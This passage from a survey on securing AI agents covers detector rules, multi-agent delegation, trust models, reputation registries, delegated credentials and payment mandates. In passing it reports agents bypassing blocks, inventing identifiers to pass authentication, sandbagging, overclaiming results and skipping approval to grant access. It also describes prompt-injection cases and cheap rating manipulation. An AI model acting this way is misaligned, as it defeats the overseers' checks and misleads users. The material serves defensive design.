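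The proof covers only detectors that output yes or no, not probabilities like these. To turn a probability into a mandatory condition, somebody must choose a cut-off, for example by blocking anything that is at least 50% likely to be a request for login details. The cut-off can be wrong too, but low readings on the other dangers can no longer cancel out a reading above it.

### How the rules did in tests

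Zabolotnii compared the rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. A correct rule would block 63 of the cases and send 24 to a reviewer, and the other 87 were harmless. The score rule used the vendor's example weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 with the threshold of 0.6. Another rule checked only whether the file path and the change's format looked permissible.

| Rule | Should be blocked, but allowed (of 63) | Should be reviewed, but allowed (of 24) | Harmless, but refused (of 87) |
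|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory conditions | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Score, example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, best settings | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Path and format only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

At the example settings, the score rule caught only seven cases, each of which triggered two warnings with a combined weight of 0.70. After the results were known, Zabolotnii tested 114 combinations of weights and threshold, and with 30 of them the score rule made the same decision as the mandatory conditions in all 174 cases. The large difference at the example settings is therefore evidence against those settings, and against scores in general only if designers tend to choose similar ones.

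The zeros for the mandatory conditions also call for caution, because Zabolotnii got them by improving the detectors and running the same cases again. In the first run, the conditions let through seven of the 24 cases that needed review. The path-and-format rule is not a fair substitute for systems like Progent either, because it did not check whether a permitted path was a link to a file elsewhere.

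A second set of cases better shows how the conditions handle unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, wrote 124 cases from a description of the policy, without seeing the detectors or earlier results. The mandatory conditions allowed 35 (44%) of the 79 cases that should have been stopped and refused one of the 45 harmless ones. The score rule with its best settings made the same mistakes, and with the vendor's settings it allowed 78 of the 79.

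Of the 35 misses, 16 were real failures. Of the other 19, two came from a fault in the test setup, eleven contained placeholder passwords that the detector ignores by design, and six weakened tests in a way the detectors were never meant to catch. The real failures included passwords inside database addresses and unusual ways of switching off a whole group of tests. The detectors should have handled 62 cases, so they missed 26% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). This lower figure depends on the study's own judgement of which misses should count.

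Zabolotnii also tested whether the contract's memory of earlier events matters. In 18 handwritten scenarios, the full contract made the intended decision every time. A version that used only the current state did so in 12, and one that kept old approvals after the facts had changed did so in 13. These scenarios show why an approval has to be tied to one version of an action, but they were written to match the policy. In a further 24 simulated episodes, an ordinary system with the same memory and rules did just as well as the contract, so there is no evidence that the contract's structure is better.

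All these cases were synthetic. The detectors behind the main comparison are private, so other researchers cannot rerun it. An earlier version of the study reported 280 cases, but an internal review found that most were near-copies, so the corrected test has 174.

### Dangers that nothing detects

If no detector responds to a password hidden in a database address, the weighted sum is zero and every mandatory condition passes. Changing the weights or the threshold cannot help. Blocking unknown results doesn't help either, because a result is unknown only when the system could not evaluate a condition that somebody wrote, and nobody writes a condition for a danger they haven't thought of.

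Ray derives a more general limit from classical statistics. For a fallible judge with given information, each rate of missed dangers has a lowest possible rate of wrongly blocked actions. Changing the threshold, combining judges or adding a layer of rules cannot lower that minimum, but giving the judge more information can. Caper's approving model, for example, wrongly blocked far fewer commands once it had a record of their effects. A company whose checks miss too much should therefore look first at what information its detectors receive.

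Tests on recorded actions can also mislead, because a blocked agent may then do something the recording does not contain. Ray shows that error rates from unblocked runs do not necessarily predict how well the checks will work once they start blocking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* surveys evidence of agents that found another unsafe route after a block and agents that invented user identifiers to pass an authentication check.

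### What strict conditions cost

Each added mandatory condition can block more harmless actions. If six conditions each wrongly fail or return "unknown" for 1% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, the system blocks 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%, of harmless actions. An agent taking 1,000 harmless actions a day would be stopped needlessly roughly 59 times. With 20 such conditions, the share rises to 18%. The main argument for using a weighted sum is that it can tolerate an occasional false warning.

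Zabolotnii's tests produced few false refusals, but they did not measure the delays and queues that refusals cause in practice. Zabolotnii acknowledges that strict conditions can lead to delayed care, denied service and unequal access to scarce reviewers. At night, for example, a hospital may have nobody free to approve an urgent medication order, and waiting could do more harm than a small error in the record. The hospital would need to name someone who takes over when the system stops. Blocking actions when a result is unknown also lets attackers halt the agent by disabling the service that supplies the information.

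A guarantee against dangerous actions is therefore not enough to judge a system by. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original one, even if the stricter policy forbids every action. Ray likewise notes that a system can meet a certified limit on missed dangers by blocking every action.

Refusing some actions can help an agent complete more work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks raised the success rate on a benchmark because they prevented actions that would have silently damaged the data and made the task impossible to finish. An agent that learns of a mistake before the data is damaged can often correct it.

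Designers can keep mandatory conditions few by reserving them for decisions where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, and use scores where a mistake would do less harm. Zabolotnii allows scores for monitoring and for choosing what happens next, as long as they never override a condition. The company with the invoice agents could make the phone call about new bank details a mandatory condition, and use a score to decide which invoices an employee checks first. A badly chosen weight might then lead the employee to check the wrong invoice first, but it could not get an attacker's account onto the approved list.

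## Delegation along a chain of agents: Google DeepMind's framework

An agent that meets every condition for an action can still hand the work to another agent, which may belong to a different company and may hand part of it on again. The principal has usually examined only the first agent in the chain. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a framework for making these handovers safe. They think the fixed rules of thumb that agents now use to delegate would probably fail in an open market of agents. Their paper reports no experiments, so evidence about its proposals has to come from other studies.

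Google DeepMind's framework defines delegation as a sequence of decisions that determines who does a task and transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Dividing a job into parts does not by itself transfer any of these. Suppose a company asks its agent to renew an insurance policy, and the agent passes the job to a broker's agent. The broker's agent needs the authority to accept terms and takes on the responsibility for renewing before the deadline. Somebody must also be accountable for the loss if the policy lapses.

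### How the task determines the trust required

The framework lists eleven properties of a task. Four of them largely determine how much the delegator has to trust whoever does it:

- **Verifiability:** how easily and cheaply someone can check the result.
- **Reversibility:** how far someone can undo the effects.
- **Criticality:** how important the task is and how bad a failure would be.
- **Contextuality:** how much background the task requires, and how sensitive that background is.

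Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of a highly verifiable task, drafting an email as reversible, and executing a trade as irreversible. The other entries in this table apply their definitions to the same three tasks.

| | Prove a theorem in a proof checker | Draft an email | Execute a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | High: the software accepts or rejects the proof | Medium: the sender can read it, but tone is a matter of taste | High for price and quantity, low for whether the trade was wise |
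| Reversibility | High | High until somebody sends it | Low |
| Criticality | Low, unless something else depends on the theorem | Usually low | Rises with the sum |
| Contextuality | Low: the theorem's statement may be enough | High: the agent may need earlier correspondence | Medium: the agent needs the account and the client's limits |

A delegator can give the theorem to a stranger, because a proof that passes the checker is valid whoever wrote it. The delegator still relies on the checker and on having stated the right theorem. The email needs more trust, even though the sender can delete a bad draft, because the sender cannot take back the private correspondence that another company's agent read to write it. A trade needs the most trust, unless a spending limit keeps the possible loss small.

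There is some evidence that agents are more reliable on tasks that are easy to verify. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested how well 19 models preserve documents over repeated editing. After 20 interactions, even the best models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had degraded the documents by 25% on average. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models made no such errors. Software can test code automatically, which makes it easier to train models on code, but the models may instead have done better because they had seen more Python than other kinds of document.

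### What the framework takes from human organisations

In economics, the principal-agent problem arises when somebody delegates to a person with different motives. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents have no hidden agenda, though an agent can still exploit a loophole in a badly specified goal. They also cite experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests or behaved differently when they detected an evaluation. In a market where agents work for different owners, the problem is a more ordinary conflict of interest. For example, a hotel chain's booking agent has a reason to recommend that chain even if it follows its instructions perfectly.

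Span of control is the number of subordinates one manager can supervise. If each agent asks its human supervisor six questions an hour, and each question takes two minutes to answer properly, supervising five agents takes all of that person's time. Adding a supervising agent would reduce the person's workload, but the company would then have to trust that agent too.

In aviation, an authority gradient is a gap in rank or experience that hinders communication. A senior pilot may leave out something that seems obvious, and a junior pilot may not dare to ask about it. Similarly, a capable agent may give a weaker one an incomplete instruction, and the weaker agent may accept it because models tend to agree with whoever instructs them.

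People who accept an authority develop a zone of indifference, a range of instructions they follow without thinking them over. A model has a similar zone, limited by its safety training and system instructions, and complies with anything inside it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous, and then question the delegator or ask a person. They would reserve most of these questions for uncertain or critical tasks to avoid approval fatigue.

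Transaction cost economics explains why companies do some work themselves and buy in the rest. Finding an outsider, negotiating and monitoring the work all cost money. An agent can likewise do a task itself, use a subagent whose abilities it knows, return to an outside agent it has worked with, or try a new one. The framework recommends that agents do short, unimportant tasks with predictable results themselves, since the overhead of delegating could exceed the task's value.

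Even when cost is no obstacle, delegation may not improve the result. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy when a model delegated search tasks. When the task needed information from after the delegating model's training cutoff, delegation could be much worse than letting the same model use the tools itself. One reason was that agents distorted the query when they passed it on. In *DecisionBench* (2026), help from other agents improved multi-step reasoning and information retrieval, but not tasks that involved long inputs or required keeping track of a long exchange.

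### How a misreading grows between A and C

Suppose a user tells assistant A that they may need $10,000 next month and asks which shares they could sell. A asks B, a financial-planning agent, to plan a sale of $10,000 in shares. B chooses the shares and, because it expects their price to fall, asks C, a trading agent, to sell them today, which C does. The user wanted only a list of options, but the sale can't be undone and may leave them with a tax bill.

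Every instruction was lawful and looked reasonable to the agent that received it. But A left out that the user only might need the money, B treated a plan as a decision, and C could not have known there had been any doubt. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of failures between agents in companies, therefore lists "decision status" among the things a handover must preserve.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers a simple model of how such losses accumulate. If each handover loses a share ε of what the principal meant, the share lost after k handovers is

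1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 0.03, the loss is about 14% after five handovers and 26% after ten. These figures are assumed. The formula also treats all losses alike, although A left out only a small part of the user's message and that changed a question into an order.

Models can pass on facts much more reliably than this when that is their only task. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent briefs containing twelve facts through a chain of six agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's message. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format, and all of them survived when each agent was told to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. With a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model, between 61% and 82% survived, depending on the format.

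But the agents in that test only had to repeat the brief, whereas A, B and C each turned an instruction into a new one. Zeng cites a study of delegated work in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and suggests that such large drops happen when each stage transforms the content or the model is weak.

Zeng also replaced a correct name with a wrong one after the third handover. Depending on the format, the wrong name was still present at the end of 83% to 100% of chains. This test used only the small model, but a better model could not have known the right name either, because nothing else in the message indicated it. C likewise has nothing to check B's order against. If A had attached the user's words, C could have compared them with the order, although C's owner would then learn more about the user's finances.

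Attenuation would also have prevented the sale if the user had allowed A only to view the portfolio, because C could not then have received the authority to sell. But attenuation would not help a user who wanted to sell and whose agents sold the wrong shares.

### Monitoring, verification and withdrawal of authority

Claude Code checks a delegated task before a subagent starts, which it can do because it controls both agents. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C across different companies, A may have no contract with C, and B may not want to reveal its supplier. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report of C's performance. A would then monitor how well B monitors others, and a trusted third party would certify B's methods.

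The signature proves that B wrote the report, but not that the report is true. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had to use subagents with agents that could not, in 1,200 runs with six models. The agents that delegated read more of the material, but their accounts of incomplete reviews were still misleading. A would have better evidence if it could see records that B and C cannot edit, such as a log of which files C opened.

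The framework allows an agent to delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If nobody can, the agent must divide the task until each part matches an available check, such as a software test or a formal proof. Tomašev and colleagues call this contract-first decomposition. The delegator can then inspect the result itself or hire an auditor. It can also require a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, or have several agents check the result and reward those that agree with the majority. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, and the paper warns against depending on a few models.

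Checks on each part can miss a problem with the whole, as with the two invoice agents. In an example from Ma and colleagues, several service agents each pay a customer compensation within their own limits, but the payments together exceed the company's maximum. Preventing this requires checking the total in software that all the agents have to go through.

The payment would stay in escrow, where neither side can take it, until the delegator has verified the result. The delegatee also deposits a sum that it may lose if the work is bad. The delegator has a set period to object and must deposit an equal amount to do so, which discourages false complaints. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides. A dispute over the theorem would be simple to settle, but settling one over whether an email was polite enough could cost more than the email itself.

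If C's mistake harms A, A holds B liable, and B can then claim against C. The original user can hardly audit every agent in a long chain, so the framework proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. In the share sale, a firebreak at B would probably have led B to ask the user. If B accepted liability instead, the user would be protected only if B's owner could pay, and that owner would presumably charge for the risk. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against placing a person in the chain who has no real control and is there only to take the blame.

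Authority can also be withdrawn during a task. For high-stakes work, an agent would receive permission only for the immediate task and only while it lasts. If the agent's reputation suddenly fell or a monitor found suspicious behaviour, software would cancel its permissions and those it had passed on. If a reversible task fails, the delegator could automatically reassign it to another agent, but if the task is critical and irreversible, the delegator should stop or ask a person. Stopping can also do damage, for example when an agent has sold one investment but not yet bought its replacement, so the delegator has to decide in advance who would finish the job.

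Widely used protocols support little of this. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, treats a task as complete when the delegatee marks it complete. It has no standard place to attach a proof or a chain of signatures. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding a field that states the required evidence, so that an agent unable to provide it would have to decline the task.

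### Six bases for trusting an unfamiliar agent

In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) compare six reasons one agent might rely on another. Their comparison is also conceptual and includes no experiments.

| Basis | What the delegator relies on | How it can be faked or fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | The issuer is careless or compromised, or the credential is out of date | Issuing and revoking credentials |
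| Claim | The agent's own description of itself | Anyone can write a false one | Almost none |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what ran | Hard to forge, but a harmful program can also run correctly | Heavy computation or special hardware |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent loses if it misbehaves | Cheating pays more than the deposit, or nobody notices | Money tied up, and a way to settle disputes |
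| Reputation | Ratings from earlier users | Fake reviewers, or a new identity after bad ratings | Time to build a record |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | It escapes the sandbox or misuses a permitted tool | Engineering work and lost usefulness |

Claims are the easiest to fake. A2A agents advertise their skills on "agent cards", and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) asks who vouches for the skills listed on a card. Proofs are the hardest to forge, but they suit only tasks that somebody can specify exactly. A proof that C executed B's order correctly would not have shown that the user wanted to sell. Constraint corresponds to permissions and, unlike the other five, provides no evidence about the agent.

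Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough, and they would require more bases as the stakes rise. Claims and credentials suffice for public, read-only queries. For consequential actions, they want proofs or several independent validators, a deposit matched to the worst possible loss, and narrow permissions that expire. Life-critical work also needs human oversight and limits that nobody can override.

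Hu and Rong partly disagree with Tomašev and colleagues about reputation. The DeepMind framework would let highly rated agents work with minimal intervention, although it keeps stricter rules for high-stakes tasks. Hu and Rong would use ratings to rank agents or decide how many extra checks to make, but never to waive a basic safeguard.

### Reputation for agents that can be copied or replaced

A public test of agent reputation is already under way. ERC-8004, a standard for registries on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party can rewrite), launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It lets agents register an identity and collect ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May.

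| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
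| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from the same source. This is only indirect evidence of coordination, since strangers may have used the same exchange. But manipulation is cheap regardless of how reliable that method is, because the registry bars owners from rating their own agents but they can get around this by opening another account.

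If ratings have a maximum v, an agent with n ratings that average m can reach a target average t with

k = n(t − m) / (v − t)

more ratings at the maximum, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four ratings of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. The registry has no practical maximum, so a single rating of 130 would do the same. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce the average of the most-rated agent from 99.9 to zero, despite its 1,552 ratings.

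Such an attack would be especially useful against a system that withdraws authority when reputation falls, because a competitor could pay less than a cent to have an honest agent's permissions cancelled mid-job. Tomašev and colleagues list reputation sabotage as a threat, but their automatic cancellation would need ratings much harder to manipulate than these.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating, which one extreme value cannot move far. To move it far, an attacker would need to add roughly as many false ratings as there are honest ones. At Base's prices, 1,552 false ratings would cost about $4, so the median helps little while accounts and ratings are nearly free. They therefore also want ratings to include proof of a real payment or task, and influence to cost more when more money is at stake. Proof of payment would only partly help, because an owner could pay their own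 agent from a second account and keep most of the money. Nobody has tested the recommended changes together.

Even honest ratings may be out of date, because they are attached to an identifier and the owner can replace the model behind it. In ERC-8004, the identifier is also a token that the owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good record without earning it. Hu and Rong would start a new probation period after a major update and reassess trust after a change of owner, but the delegator would first have to find out that either had happened.

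Copying creates the opposite problem, because a thousand copies of one agent can have a thousand separate records even though a planted instruction that deceives one would probably deceive them all. An agent with bad ratings can also return under a new identity, which researchers call whitewashing. An entry fee makes this more expensive, but honest newcomers have to pay it too.

Ratings may work better if they are attached to a company that would lose money or face legal action when its agent misbehaves. Delegators would then depend on whoever verifies the company's identity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* observes that practical reputation systems often bring back trusted authorities in this way, which undermines the aim of avoiding them. It adds that ratings favour established agents and respond slowly to harms that are hard to trace, such as a leak of private data.

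The stronger bases of trust are less developed. ERC-8004 also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no live version of it. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, an August 2026 survey, describes most work on staking, insurance and related mechanisms as local protocols, architectural proposals or single prototypes. For now, someone who wants an unfamiliar agent to make a trade has to rely mainly on limiting how much the agent can lose.

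## Proof of who authorised what: delegated credentials and payment mandates

When an agent orders a train ticket, the railway has to decide whether a person authorised the order, usually without knowing the agent or the conversation that led to the request. Most online services use a credential, such as a password or a token (a piece of data that gives its holder access), to establish who is making a request (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation). They rely on the trust assumption that whoever presents a valid credential is acting as its owner wishes.

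### Why a borrowed login fails

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it the user's password or a browser where the user is already logged in. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern. The railway then receives the same credential whether the user or the agent sends it, so it cannot set a lower spending limit for the agent. Its logs attribute every purchase to the user, so if the user later denies making one, the railway cannot use them to establish who did.

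The agent also inherits the user's ambient authority over the whole account. It only needs to buy one ticket, but a planted instruction could make it look up past journeys, add a payment card or change the password.

The service also cannot allow for the agent's weaknesses. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so its diagnosis ignores the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat attached to it. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

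Companies sometimes lend an agent a shared administrator account, which is even riskier. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant meant to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. With an administrator's account, it could have succeeded, and the change would have looked legitimate in the log.

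### A separate identity and a narrow token

The first remedy is to give the agent its own identity. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says an agent that sorts support tickets should act as itself because it does a job for the business. It should have permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. He says an agent that changes infrastructure for an engineer should also have its own identity, but each request should carry the engineer's identity too, so that the agent can do only what both it and the engineer are permitted to do.

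Adding a limit for the current task gives three sets of permitted actions. If U is what the user may do, G what the service allows this agent to do, and T what the user has delegated for this task, the agent may do only what is in all three:

U ∩ G ∩ T.

For example, a railway might let users buy any ticket and change their account settings, but let agents only buy tickets. If a user delegates the purchase of one ticket, the agent may buy that ticket and do nothing else.

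OAuth, the standard behind the scopes that MiniScope uses, has extensions that make this possible. With OAuth Token Exchange, the agent presents evidence of the user's login and of its own identity to an authorisation server, which issues a new token that records both. The service can then distinguish the agent's requests from the user's and look up U and G. Rich Authorization Requests express T. They can name one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard, while a traditional scope might cover every dashboard in a company.

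Vuppala gives the example of an invented employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The system takes her identity from her login and checks that she may request viewing access. When she confirms, it records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request. If the connection fails and the agent resends the request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A separate service holds the credential for granting access and acts only on an approval recorded in the workflow. If Emily urges the assistant to skip the approver, the application refuses.

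Emily's confirmation would prove nothing if the agent could click the approve button itself, so for riskier requests Vuppala wants evidence that the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login credential stored on the user's device). He also points out that neither OAuth extension determines what Emily may delegate. The organisation has to decide that, and the application has to enforce it.

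South and colleagues propose a similar design for agents that deal with outside services, though they do not test it. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. The service can then check three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, authorises this agent to act for this user within stated limits.

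The delegation token refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash of each, which is a short value that changes if anyone alters the data. This prevents another agent from using the token as its own. An LLM can turn the user's plain-language instructions into rules that set the limits, as in Progent, and the user reviews them. South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce by itself.

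With this design, users may have to log in separately to authorise the agent at each service, and the identity provider can track which services the agent uses. The paper discusses an alternative, verifiable credentials, which can work without a central provider and reveal only the facts a service needs. However, support for renewing and revoking them is less mature.

### Expiry, revocation and attenuation

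Many tokens work for anyone who has a copy. NIST therefore recommends tokens that are narrow in scope and valid only for a particular service, and it warns against long-lived ones. It also mentions Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a standard that ties a token to a cryptographic key. The sender must prove it holds the key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

Another option is a proxy that attaches the credential to each request, so the agent never sees it. Thakker warns that if the proxy does this for any request, a hijacked agent can use all the access the credential grants. He adds that a short-lived token offers little protection if a refresh token, which can obtain new ones, is stored beside it.

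Expiry ends the agent's authority at a set time, and revocation can end it sooner. But a service can detect a revocation only by checking with the issuer. If the service accepts any correctly signed token until the expiry time, a one-hour token revoked after ten minutes remains usable for another 50. Checking every request would close this gap, but it would add some delay and stop the agent whenever the issuer is offline. Revocation also cannot undo a purchase the agent has already made.

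An agent that passes on part of its task should attenuate its authority. If T₁ is what the first agent may do and T₂ what the second may do on its behalf, this requires

T₂ ⊆ T₁.

Suppose the ticket-buying agent asks another agent to look up train times. The second agent needs permission to search but not to pay. If the first agent forwarded its own token, the second could buy the ticket too, and an attacker would have another place to steal the token. NIST describes the Transaction Tokens specification as exploratory work on this problem. The tokens would carry the authorisation along the chain and help ensure that it narrows at each step.

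The agents must also agree on what the permission covers. In South and colleagues' example, a project-management agent asks another company's accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it interprets the request as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the first agent or the user approves that interpretation. This creates a precise record, but somebody still has to notice if the interpretation is too broad.

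### What NIST has settled so far

Many of these components exist, but there is no complete standard way to combine them for agents yet. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with commercial products, asked for advice in February 2026. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), drew more than 600 responses.

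Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it must not be able to alter the log of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. Vuppala's design does this by keeping the credential for granting access away from the assistant.

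NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems. In November, the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave the status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

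Progress is likely to be slower for consumers than for companies. An employer controls its own login system and can register every agent it uses, while a railway has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as early. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

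### One train ticket for at most €80

In a purchase, the seller and the payment company both need evidence that the buyer agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this through mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorised. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch. The launch version had an intent mandate for the user's request and a cart mandate for the final basket. Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, instead has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for paying. Each can be open, meaning it sets limits, or closed, meaning it covers one purchase.

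Suppose Maria asks her agent to buy a ticket from Cologne to Berlin for Friday morning, for at most €80, while she is in a meeting. The purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate for one ticket on that route on Friday morning, and an open Payment Mandate with the €80 limit. Both include the agent's public key, which others can use to check its signature, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
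2. A trusted surface, such as a confirmation screen in a payment app, shows Maria the limits. AP2 does not allow an LLM to run this screen. She approves, and the app signs both mandates with her key.
3. The agent finds a ticket for €74. The railway sends it a signed checkout, which states the ticket and price.
4. The agent creates a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate, each tied to this checkout by a hash. It signs both with its own key.
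5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies Maria's payment details. Software there checks the signatures, compares €74 with €80 and returns a payment credential limited to this purchase.
6. The agent sends that credential and both Checkout Mandates to the railway. The railway checks that the ticket matches its own offer and Maria's limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this purchase.
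7. The railway and the processor return receipts showing whether they accepted the mandates.

If the ticket had cost €95, the credential provider would have refused at step 5, no matter what had persuaded the agent to choose it. AP2 requires these checks to run in deterministic code, so they resist planted text as Progent's checker does.

If Maria had been available, she could have approved the final €74 purchase herself. The trusted surface would have shown her the actual ticket, and she would have signed the closed mandates. She could then have noticed a wrong departure time, but the agent could not have bought the ticket during her meeting.

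### What each signature proves

| Signature | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's, on the open mandates | Someone with her key approved these limits for this agent | That she read them, or that they match what she wanted |
| The railway's, on the checkout | Someone with the railway's key offered this ticket at this price | That it was the best ticket for her |
| The agent's, on the closed mandates | Someone with the agent's key chose this ticket | That the agent chose wisely or that nobody deceived it |
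| The processor's, on the payment receipt | Someone with the processor's key accepted or rejected the payment | That Maria got a ticket she can use |

A signature shows only that somebody used the right key. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens, get into government email accounts and take more than 60,000 emails from one agency. AP2 also lets services rely on approved agent providers to vouch for the user's mandate, in which case the proof that Maria agreed is only as reliable as the provider's own check.

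All the signatures can also be valid when the agent has been deceived. Suppose someone plants a notice on a travel site saying that Friday's cheaper trains are cancelled. The agent believes it and buys a €79 ticket although one for €39 was available. Every check passes, and Maria loses €40. The mandate still limited her loss, because the same trick could not have made her pay €300.

The checks cover only limits written into the mandate in a form software can evaluate. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, but each needs a defined format and a rule for testing it. These are easy to write for a price or a date and much harder for "a quiet seat where I can work". The agent also drafts the limits. If it leaves out the date and Maria doesn't notice, a ticket for Saturday will pass. A trusted screen can display the mandate accurately, but she may still approve a mistake. Anthropic's testers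 approved most of the dangerous commands that their screens displayed accurately.

Another risk is that the agent reuses a mandate. With an €80 limit, it could buy two tickets at €74 each, for a total of €148. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. A credential provider that keeps a record of used mandates could refuse the second payment without relying on the agent.

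Version 0.2 does not cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, so Maria's agent could not use it to hand the purchase to an agent that specialises in rail travel. It explains how to check mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but does not specify who should win.

### Actual and apparent authority

A US court would start with what Maria authorised. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US law on acting for someone else, distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority depends on what a third party reasonably believes the principal has authorised, and that belief must also come from something the principal said or did. An agent therefore cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to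 have permission.

The difference matters if the agent exceeds its limit. Suppose Maria gives the agent her railway password, tells it to spend at most €80, and it buys a €95 ticket with her saved card. She did not grant actual authority for that purchase, but the railway received an order from her account and had no way to know about the limit. If a court treated the agent like a human representative, the railway could argue that sharing the password had created apparent authority, and Maria might have to pay.

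A mandate weakens that argument if the railway can see the €80 limit in it, because the railway could no longer reasonably believe that she had authorised €95. If the limit is only in the Payment Mandate, the railway may not see it, but the credential provider will see it and should refuse to pay. South and colleagues argue more generally that verifiable delegation reduces the need to rely on appearances.

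They also warn that nobody knows how courts will adapt these doctrines to AI agents, since concepts like intent and consent are hard to apply to software. But a company cannot necessarily avoid responsibility by treating its software as a separate party. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, and it lost. That case concerned what a company told its own customer, so it does not settle whether a customer is bound by a purchase her agent made.

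Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one ignores it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. Checking mandates could be such a procedure. For example, a railway that agreed to check the date but did not might have to take back a ticket for the wrong day.

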